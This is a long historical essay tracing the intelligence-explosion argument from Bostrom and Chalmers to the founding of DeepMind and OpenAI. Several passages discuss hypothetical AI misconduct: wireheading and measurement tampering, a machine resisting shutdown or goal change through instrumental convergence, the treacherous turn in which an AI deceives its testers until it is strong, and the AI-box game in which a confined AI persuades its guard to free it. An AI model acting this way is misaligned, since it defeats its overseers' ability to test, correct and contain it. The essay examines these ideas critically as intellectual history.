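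Bostrom worked through the example of a machine that fully understands its own design and can rewire itself, and whose makers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. The machine will skip the physics and switch on the pleasure, a failure called wireheading, which Yudkowsky discussed four years later. Bostrom's solution was to give the machine a goal outside itself. If its goal is to solve the physics problem, it gains nothing by fooling itself into believing that it has. The solution is incomplete, because somebody still has to specify the outside goal so that the machine can't satisfy it by tampering with its own measurements.

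The intelligence explosion takes up very little of these early papers. In a draft dated 10 December 1997, Bostrom (1997) gave it one sentence, in which AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec but not Good or Vinge.

Most of Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is about hardware. In the published version, he estimated the brain's computing power at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was a thousand times lower. The fastest computer of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

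An IBM machine had passed the lower figure by 2005, so Bostrom's hardware forecast was about right. His software forecast was less accurate. He expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules, and thought that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train the largest AI models.

Bostrom thanked Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and others for comments on earlier versions. This is good evidence that people from the Extropians list helped with the paper, though not that they gave him the idea of the feedback loop. He also wrote that a mind no better than a human one but much faster "has been called" a weak superintelligence, but did not say by whom. Vinge had drawn the same distinction in almost the same words in 1993.

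In early 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), they wanted a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed machine intelligence with nuclear war and nanotechnology among the threats to humanity's future. Bostrom was at Yale by then, and the paper was peer reviewed, but it appeared in a scholarly journal that the association had started. The paper also gave philosophers who weren't interested in the singularity a reason to care about it, as long as they agreed that a small chance of extinction is worth studying.

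Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) condensed much of the mailing-list argument into six pages of conference proceedings. Bostrom wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and cited Vinge's talk and the 1998 debate about it. He cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) for the view that the machine's top goal should be friendliness. He also cited a game in which Yudkowsky, playing an AI locked in a computer, persuaded his human guard to release him. Bostrom called the game "preliminary experimental evidence", though a contest between two people is weak evidence.

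Bostrom argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, because someone who cares about you also wants to keep caring about you. He recognised that the argument only works for a mind with a clear top goal. People may not have one, and engineers do not know how to write one into the neural networks that dominate AI today.

Bostrom's conclusion is surprising given what came later. He thought that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology in war, and that building it with great care "as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk.

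### Chalmers's premises

In 2010 the argument reached a wider philosophical audience when David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The article developed from a talk he had given at the Singularity Summit the year before. Hutter called it the first comprehensive treatment of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

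Chalmers started from Good's paragraph and rebuilt it with three levels of machine. AI is at human level, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

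Each line carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are far longer than the one Yudkowsky had once given for an intelligence explosion, which was between an hour and a year.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that engineers could in principle simulate a brain, and that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, people should be able to as well. The second premise depends on how they build AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as better programming or more computing power, they can go on to build AI+. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend the method to produce superhuman children. This is a better answer than Good's to Bowden's remark that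 there is an easier way of making people.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that a designer who is 10% more intelligent can design a system that is at least 10% more intelligent in turn. In the earlier toy calculation, this means *r* never falls below 1. Chalmers listed diminishing returns as a possible obstacle, but he thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines, would choose not to continue.

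The journal printed a long series of replies in 2012. Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman criticized the appeal to evolution. They argued that anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens, so our own existence doesn't show that it was easy. Hutter asked what it would mean for intelligence to explode, and whether minds would notice speeding up if everything around them sped up too. Hanson accepted that machines would become much more capable but saw their conflict with people as a version of the old conflict between generations. Chalmers had suggested confining the first such machines to a simulated world, and Yampolskiy examined how information might leak out.

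The exchange showed which premises people disputed but produced almost no evidence about the proportionality thesis. None of the participants could measure intelligence well enough to say whether making a designer 10% more intelligent would make its design 10% more intelligent, or 3%.

### The equation

By 2014 Bostrom had been running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for nine years. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), he dropped the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations". He wanted to present the idea of an intelligence explosion without relying on Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological progress.

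His model of it, which *Don't Fear the Reaper* sets out and criticises, is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance,

or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from programmers or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, in other words how much effort each gain takes.

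Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and every extra point takes 10 units of effort. If its programmers put in 100 units a year, it gains 10 points a year. If the system instead does the work itself, putting in as many units a year as it has points, and recalcitrance stays at 10, it gains 10 points in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third. After ten years it scores about 259, and after fifty about 11,700.

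If effort instead stays at 100 units and recalcitrance doubles every year, the calculation matches the earlier toy one with *r* at one half, and the score never passes 120. If effort and recalcitrance rise in proportion, the system keeps gaining 10 points a year and there is no intelligence explosion. *Don't Fear the Reaper* uses calculus to reach much the same result, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. It may well rise, since a system is likely to find the easy improvements first.

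The equation is true almost by definition, because recalcitrance means effort per unit of progress. Bostrom therefore needs evidence about the two quantities, and he offers no units for either. Even the first case above is only exponential growth at 10% a year. A takeoff in days would require an enormous growth rate, or recalcitrance that fell as the system improved. Damien Sullivan had asked on the Extropians list in 1998 about the difference between explosive and exponential growth.

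Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff, which the online reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* lists as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He took the faster two seriously partly because a new human-level AI might make some gains very easily, for example by quickly reading the whole internet or moving to much more hardware. One commenter on the post found this weak, arguing that developers would probably have used those resources already to reach human level, and that each can only be used up once.

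*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, collected further objections. Hanson thought intelligence consists of many separate mental tools, so one project could not outpace the rest of the world by improving it in a single place. The researcher Katja Grace questioned the "crossover point", at which the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do. She found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected AI might hit a wall of complexity, and remarked that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. He later became one of the most prominent scientists to warn about the risks of AI.

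### Why an explosion would be dangerous

In Good's account, whether an intelligence explosion turns out well depends on whether the machine is docile. Bostrom combined the idea of an explosion with three other claims to argue that the outcome is bad by default.

The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence is only skill at achieving goals. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. The thesis contradicts Yudkowsky's early belief that a clever enough machine would be good. But it covers only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, and a company that trains a machine on human writing and human approval is not picking a goal at random.

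The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. A machine whose goal is to count grass will count more of it if nobody switches it off, nobody changes its goal, and it has more computers and land. This gives a reason for what Good had only assumed in 1970, that the machine would want to stay on. Burden reports that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued before Bostrom, in a 2008 paper, that goal-seeking systems would develop such "drives".

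Both claims would matter less if people could test a machine and correct it. Bostrom therefore added the treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. He imagines researchers who keep an AI in a sealed test environment, watch it cooperate, adjust it, get excellent results and let it out. A friendly machine would pass their tests, but so would a hostile one that understood its situation, so the results would not show which kind they had built.

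That is true only if the machine never slips up, though. It has to become good at deception before anyone catches it trying, and a machine that improves slowly, through many versions, will probably be bad at deception first. Like much else in the book, the treacherous turn is far more worrying if the takeoff is fast.

### Whom the book credits

Bostrom wrote that Good "might have been the first" to state the essentials of the scenario, and quoted the 1965 paragraph with its proviso about docility. In the 2003 paper, he had written that superintelligence may be "the last invention humans ever need to make" without naming Good. In his 2005 history he named Good but ended the quotation at "ever make" with a full stop, so one of the most widely read writers on AI risk had also spread the version without the proviso, nine years before he restored it.

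The book credits Vinge and Kurzweil with popularising the singularity, but not with the argument. It credits Yudkowsky with particular ideas, including the idea that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, and his 2004 proposal for choosing the machine's goals.

In the main text of its opening chapter, *Superintelligence* moves straight from Vinge and Kurzweil to Good in 1965, leaving out Good's 1958 lecture, Campbell's self-improving machines and the mailing lists. Bostrom knew how much the lists had contributed. In 2005 he had written that the best online discussions were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. A reader who knew only the book's opening would think that Good had the idea in 1965 and Bostrom worked it out half a century later, and would miss the amateurs who did much of the work in between.

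### Paperclips

The subject's best-known example, a machine that turns the world into paperclips, is hard to attribute.

Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions paperclips twice. He first wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. This passage doesn't mention anyone wanting or asking for paperclips. Later he imagined well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, which leads it to turn first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He gave no source for the example.

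Yudkowsky has given a competing account, in which the paperclip example originated with him and makes a different point. In his version, the programmers try to give the machine some other goal, but training goes wrong and the machine ends up valuing a tiny molecular shape that happens to look a bit like a paperclip.

Bostrom has the better evidence for having originated the paperclip example. His 2003 paper is a dated text, while Yudkowsky's account is a later recollection. Bostrom had also presented the same idea in the 1998 debate, with his park-bench machine. He wondered then why anyone would build one, and the programmers' mistake in the 2003 paper looks like his answer. The word "paperclip" could still have come from Yudkowsky, since the two men read the same mailing lists, and a message from him predating the paper would settle it. Yudkowsky had already described a similar machine in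 2001, one that turns the solar system into computers.

The popular version differs from all of these. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, describes a system tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory, then quotes the 2003 paper, which has no factory owner. Bostrom made the change himself in the 2014 book, where an AI that manages production in a factory gets the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

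| Version | What the people wanted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003, first passage | Not stated | Nothing; the goal is simply arbitrary |
| Bostrom, 2003, second passage | Something good | They designed the goals badly |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Paperclips | The machine did what they asked, without limit |
| Yudkowsky's account | Something else | Training produced a goal nobody chose |

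The differences matter because each version suggests a different remedy. If the problem is a careless order, people should word their orders better, but Burden explains that this is harder than it sounds. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and stop can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it may turn the planet into equipment for recounting them. If Yudkowsky is right, even perfect wording would not help, because nobody knows how to make a machine adopt the intended goal. Someone who has heard only the factory version may reasonably conclude that a sensible manager could prevent the disaster.

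### How people received the book

*Superintelligence* is a dense book, and its success surprised people. *The New Yorker*'s "The Philosopher of Doomsday" (2015) called it a "curious" work of non-fiction that had become a *New York Times* best-seller. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014, and Bill Gates did soon afterwards.

Some of the public concern that year predated the book. Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article about the dangers of superintelligent AI in May 2014, two months before the book came out, though some of them may already have known Bostrom's papers.

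Academic reviewers were divided. Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI, called the book by far the best work on the subject and thought it had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can ignore the risks of AI for now. But he did not think it had shown that a rapid explosion was likely, and he found the last chapters short on practical advice. For instance, Bostrom wanted societies to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but said little about which ones or how.

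In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) argued that the threat from superintelligence should not make people delay AI. He distinguished unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. If controlling AI is the first kind, the lack of a solution so far is a poor reason to wait. The paper appeared in the journal that Bostrom's association had founded. In 2003, Bostrom himself had wanted superintelligence to be developed as soon as possible.

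Other critics mistakenly thought Bostrom was predicting that superintelligence was near. Bostrom (2014) replied that he had no strong opinion about when it would come. He had become more cautious since 1997, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers and people worried about AI to a hotel in Puerto Rico for three days. To attract busy people, Tegmark sent an invitation with two photographs, one of a man digging his car out of the snow and one of the hotel's beach.

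The two groups had hardly talked before the meeting, and each thought the other crazy or reckless, according to *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention* in which Tegmark and Bostrom recall the event. The guests included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk, Russell, the founders of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI that December. Tegmark remembers people changing their minds about one another over lunch and wine. At the end, Musk promised $10 million for research on AI safety.

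No reporters attended and nobody recorded the discussions, so the account of the lunches depends on participants' memories, and Tegmark has good reason to remember his own conference as a turning point. The money is easier to confirm, because Brundage reported the same sum that year and added that $1.5 million of it would go to a centre led by Bostrom.

The institute also published an open letter that month calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people eventually signed it. Someone who thought the intelligence explosion was nonsense could sign it without embarrassment, which was probably one reason it succeeded. Tegmark says the taboo began to fade once researchers saw that safety could mean concrete technical work instead of calls to stop.

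The institute took up superintelligence again two years later, when it held a second conference at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles. The Last Invention conflates the two meetings. The last principle, headed "Common Good", states that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit all humanity. In his book, Bostrom had proposed a "common good principle", quoted by Brundage, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. The shared name and nearly identical wording are much better evidence of influence than an ordinary resemblance would be. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who now run OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the principles.

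## The founding of DeepMind

DeepMind's founders went to the Puerto Rico meeting as employees of Google, which had bought their company a year earlier. They had started it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out four years after that, so it cannot have inspired them. There is fairly good evidence that Yudkowsky's circle found them their first investor. The usual story is that they had already got the idea from that circle, but the evidence for this is more mixed and differs between the founders.

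### Shane Legg's two sources

Shane Legg, a New Zealander with a background in mathematics, worked in the late 1990s at Webmind, Ben Goertzel's AI company in New York. According to later histories, Yudkowsky gave a talk there in 2000, while Legg was on the staff. This is plausible, since Goertzel was writing about the Extropians and the new Singularity Institute that year. But the accounts are based on later recollection, and they don't establish what Legg learned from the talk.

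In 2000 Yudkowsky still wanted to build a seed AI as soon as possible and may not yet have been worried about the danger, so his talk may not have alerted Legg to it.

Legg has credited Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as an influence. He told TIME in 2023 that he had read it more than twenty years earlier, while working as a software engineer, and had concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Kurzweil's own date was 2029, which is consistent with his account. Legg barely changed his forecast afterwards, giving 2028 again in a 2011 interview and "2030-ish" in 2022.

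These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kurzweil could have given Legg the date, and with it a reason to return to university in 2003. But Kurzweil was relaxed about the danger, so Legg's concern about it probably came from someone else or from his own thinking.

### Who coined "artificial general intelligence"

The term "artificial general intelligence", which describes what DeepMind set out to build, also came out of Legg's time with Goertzel. *The road to AGI* (2022), an episode of DeepMind's podcast, introduces Legg as the man who coined it, though many people credit Goertzel.

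In AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel credits the term "artificial general intelligence" to either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur. He recalls that around 2001 or 2002 he was editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he disliked because it implied that ordinary, specialised AI wasn't real. Legg or Voss proposed the new term when the contributors discussed alternatives by email. Psychologists already used "general intelligence" for what IQ tests measure, so the term only needed one more word. The computer scientist Pei Wang preferred "general artificial intelligence", but the others worried about how the abbreviation GAI would sound.

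The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was already in print by then. Its earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 abstract for a poster at a Foresight Institute conference. The abstract described the technology as one of two that would upset the military balance. The full paper, which has the same title, argues that if machines could run arms production without human workers, a country could multiply its arsenal quickly, and rivals of about equal strength would then feel pressure to build up first. Gubrud was warning about an arms race between governments, with people still in command of the machines.

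According to Goertzel, Gubrud approached him about the term only after the book had come out. This suggests the contributors reinvented it without knowing of Gubrud's paper, though some may have heard it in the same nanotechnology circles and forgotten. The phrase is also easy to invent, and Goertzel jokes that he is waiting for a Russian to turn up who published it in 1953.

As far as anyone knows, Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence". Legg or Voss proposed it again about five years later, and Goertzel's book spread it. The old emails could show whether it was Legg or Voss, if anyone still has them.

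### A thesis on superintelligent machines

Legg wrote his doctoral thesis in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter. The university's notice, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), dates the defence to 17 June 2008. The thesis is about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

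Legg and Hutter also used these ideas to define intelligence as a number. An agent is dropped into every possible computable environment and earns a score between 0 and 1 in each. Its intelligence is

sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × score,

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in them would have an intelligence of 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.7.

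The human level has no special status under this definition, and AIXI has the highest possible score. The rewards can be for anything, which anticipates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. AIXI would also need infinite computing power.

According to its abstract, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008) ends with the "big picture implications" of superintelligent machines. In the closing pages, Legg wrote that such a machine would come close to "absolute power" and that people should prepare for it. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, attributes those words to interviews, which makes it sound as if he said them after DeepMind became famous, but he wrote them two years before the company was founded.

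The thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. *ExtroBritannia*, an announcement on the Extropians' successor list, mentions the prize in an October 2009 biography of Legg. Because this record is dated, it gives much better evidence than the talk at Webmind does that Legg and the institute knew of each other's work before DeepMind existed.

### The Halloween scenario

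After his doctorate, Legg moved to University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, another researcher, in 2009. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, emphasizes a lecture Legg gave in 2009 on the danger of AI.

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave one such lecture to about fifty people at a transhumanist meeting at Birkbeck College. Wood (2009) described it on his blog two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. The post shows what Legg was telling people in London at the time, but it doesn't mention Hassabis, so we can't tell from it whether he was there or whether this was the lecture Mallaby had in mind.

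On his last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations a second, and that researchers would understand both deep neural networks and how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AI. Some would get promising results on desktops and receive time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. An almost human-level program could suddenly become superintelligent, and there would still be no practical theory of how to make it friendly.

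In this scenario, the jump comes from moving an existing program to hardware that people have already built, much like the spare computing power in Yudkowsky's 1998 argument. The machine doesn't have to design anything, which makes the scenario easier to believe than a long series of self-improvements, but such a jump can happen only once.

Legg was right that many groups would work on such systems. He was also right about the supercomputers, the first of which reached that speed in 2022. The sudden jump did not happen, partly because developers needed the biggest computers to reach high ability at all, so they had no finished desktop program to move to a faster machine.

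### Legg's quarrel with the Singularity Institute

Legg shared the Singularity Institute's worry but disagreed with its remedy. In 2009 he wrote that the institute seemed to think only a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design could be safe. He thought betting everything on one heavily restricted project would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation to fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would focus on making its design safe.

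Two years later Legg gave a further reason, which was that nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so any abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. A reader replied that researchers can study a range of possible designs and check which are safe before building any. Engineers can do this for a bridge because they know the physics in advance, but in 2011 nobody could have done it for the AI systems that companies went on to build. This makes Legg's position look reasonable, although his approach leaves less time for safety work.

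He also changed the account of what would follow human-level AI, expecting the team that understood the machine to scale it well past human ability before it began to improve itself. After that, he thought, self-improvement could be very fast, or it could be impossible if each gain in intelligence took ever more computing power. He therefore helped bring the argument into a company without knowing whether the explosion would happen. He still ranked AI first among the century's risks, with engineered diseases close behind, and guessed that the chance of early human extinction from badly made AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

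### What Hassabis already had

Hassabis became interested in AI independently of Legg. He was a chess prodigy who co-wrote a best-selling computer game at about sixteen, studied computer science at Cambridge and started a games company. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis listed his early influences as science fiction, biographies of Alan Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds and formal systems. According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, he read Hofstadter in 1994, when Yudkowsky was fourteen or fifteen, and concluded that year that formal logic alone could not produce intelligence.

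These are later recollections, but Hassabis's career supports them. He tried to build AI into his company's games, then took a doctorate in neuroscience to look for ideas for algorithms. He found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also have trouble imagining new scenes. A machine that plans ahead may likewise need to draw on stored experience.

Hassabis planned for DeepMind to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The plan resembles Good's "last invention", but that is weak evidence that Hassabis took it from Good, especially because the plan doesn't require a machine that improves itself. Human scientists could still use a single capable AI system as a tool to help solve many problems.

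Fiction may have influenced how Hassabis saw his role. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, he identifies strongly with Ender Wiggin, the boy in Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* whose skill at games decides a war with an alien species. The reviewer sees a tension between this and Hassabis's wish to be a pure scientist. By June 2026 Hassabis had also adopted Vinge's term, predicting that people would look back on the present as the "foothills of the singularity".

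Legg seems to have added a theory of general intelligence and a serious concern about the danger. He also had the right contacts.

### The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. British investors did not understand the plan, so in August 2010 the founders looked for investors at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a list of recordings, shows that Hassabis spoke on combining neuroscience with machine learning as a "new approach to AGI". It also shows that Legg spoke on measuring intelligence and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

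Accounts differ on how Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel. *Book Review*, a summary of Mallaby's biography on the blog Millicosm, says that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. But when Mallaby told the story at a launch event, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he left out both Legg and Yudkowsky. In that version, Hassabis meets Thiel, a strong chess player, and remarks that the secret of chess is the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invites him to his house the next day, and Hassabis makes his pitch there. Cade Metz had already told the chess story in *Genius Makers* (2021).

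Both accounts can be true, since Hassabis and Thiel could have been introduced and then talked about chess. The chess story explains the outcome by Hassabis's charm, but he had to meet Thiel before his charm could matter. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so the story may mainly reflect what Hassabis remembers. The account of the introduction is a later recollection, but it is credible because Thiel had been giving money to Yudkowsky's institute since 2006 and Legg had known its people for at least a year.

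Hagey puts the investment at $2.25 million, Mallaby said "two million bucks" for half the company, and Hassabis remembers a couple of million. Hagey's figure is probably exact and the others rounded.

### Would DeepMind have existed anyway?

Hassabis says that he would have worked on AI whatever happened, in a university if necessary, and his career before 2010 makes this easy to believe. But a company needed money, and few people would provide it at the time. In *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, Legg recalls that AGI was then "lunatic fringe" and that researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. Mallaby thinks that nobody but Thiel was crazy enough to invest. That is hard to prove, since the founders had approached only some investors, but they had certainly failed to raise money in Britain.

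The money also came close to running out. DeepMind's first test was *Pong*, a simple 1970s tennis game, which its program had to learn from some 20,000 pixels without being told where the ball was. For months the program lost every game 21–0. The founders were taking no salary, and Hassabis began to wonder whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program scored a point, and soon it was winning. If the company had had enough money for one year less, it might have closed before then.

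On the other hand, investors became much more interested in AI after 2012, when a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A founder with Hassabis's record could probably have raised money then. Without Yudkowsky's circle, a similar company would most likely have started two or three years later, perhaps without Legg. Google and others would still have pursued neural networks. The circle's clearest effects were that DeepMind started earlier and had a founder who worried about the dangers of AI.

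It is less clear that the intelligence explosion argument persuaded Thiel. He had funded an institute that worked on it, but he could have backed DeepMind because he liked the founders or hoped to make a fortune. According to Mallaby, his partners kept asking what the product was and eventually stopped investing.

### Safety conditions

Legg brought his concern into the company from the start. He talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed, partly to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, told TIME that these conversations made her worry about her children's future. Legg also led a technical safety team that worked on making powerful AI systems behave as their makers intend. In 2023 he put the chance of solving that problem by 2028 at 70%.

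Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, for £400 million according to Mallaby. As a condition of the sale, the founders required Google to set up an AI ethics board. Hassabis said the following year that the terms also ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. Only the board has much to do with the intelligence explosion, since someone who rejected that idea entirely could still object to AI weapons.

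Google never published a list of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it did anything. One commenter on the podcast excerpts concluded from press reports that DeepMind's safety committee had never used its power. The commenter compared it with Facebook's promise to WhatsApp's founders that the app would stay free of advertising, which Facebook did not keep. The conclusion about the committee is an outsider's guess, but the comparison is apt, because after a sale the buyer controls the money and the computers, and the founders have to rely on a contract.

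The rest of DeepMind's safety plan was close to what Legg had proposed in 2009. In 2022 Hassabis said that as AI approached human level, the best thing might be to pause, study the systems in detail and perhaps prove mathematically what they could and couldn't do. He wanted the world's best mathematicians to help. This plan would work only if someone recognised the right moment and was free to stop. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Hassabis told Mallaby, "this is war". The following April Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

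### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis was also connected with Elon Musk through Thiel, who had invested in both men's companies. In Mallaby's account, Musk told Hassabis that his rocket company, SpaceX, was the most important project in the world, because people could go to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that if his AI wanted to follow them there, it would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said, "I think I want to do AI, too."

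Maureen Dowd told the story differently in a 2017 profile of Musk for *Vanity Fair*. In her version, Hassabis says that his own project, superintelligence, is the most important. Musk answers that this is one reason to colonise Mars, as a refuge in case AI turns on humanity, and Hassabis then replies that the AI would follow. Musk is already worried about the danger in Dowd's version, whereas in Mallaby's he learns of it from Hassabis. Both versions come from recollections of a private conversation, and each man has a reason to prefer the one in which he saw the danger first.

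The accounts agree that Hassabis made the remark about Mars. Musk later tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk did not have enough computers. The year after Google bought DeepMind, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival.

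## The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founding is much better documented than DeepMind's. Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, and the case made public emails from 2015 onwards in which the founders discussed superintelligence while deciding what to do about it.

### Altman and Musk before OpenAI

In a February 2014 blog post, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, picked AI as the technology that people were probably ignoring, although he thought it likely wouldn't work. A year later he was much more worried. His *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

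Much of the post resembles Bostrom's book. Altman wrote that a machine could wipe people out without ill will, because it needed the resources they were using, and that survival would be a useful subgoal for many goals. He thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical" because of recursive self-improvement, though it might also be gradual.

Altman described this progress as a double exponential, since computers and human-written programs were improving exponentially and self-improving software would too. That doesn't follow, because if hardware and software each double every year, their combined effect quadruples every year, which is still ordinary exponential growth. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so ability might double in one year, quadruple in the next and grow sixteenfold in the third. Self-improvement could produce such growth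 if each gain sped up the next one enough, but Altman gave no reason to expect that.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate machine intelligence. He suggested that developers work on computers cut off from the internet, and that a person intervene before each round of self-improvement. He doubted that these measures would stop anything except accidents, because people would be the weak link. He referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments", which Yudkowsky had made famous by playing the AI.

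Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and the AI researcher Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The acknowledgment shows that, in the year he helped start OpenAI, Altman was in contact with people who took the intelligence explosion seriously.

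By then Altman had little patience with sceptics. In *Technology predictions*, he listed the dismissal of superhuman machine intelligence alongside famous mistakes, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark that atomic power was "moonshine".

Musk's public warnings came earlier but contained less of the argument. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", as Neuron Makers recounts. He did not mention machines that design better machines in either remark.

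Greg Brockman, another founder, had organised a LessWrong reading group while he worked at the payments company Stripe. The LessWrong website grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, so Brockman had encountered the ideas of Yudkowsky's circle before he worked on AI. But many of those posts are about human reasoning, and he could have run the group without agreeing with Yudkowsky.

### From regulation to a laboratory

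On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the emails.

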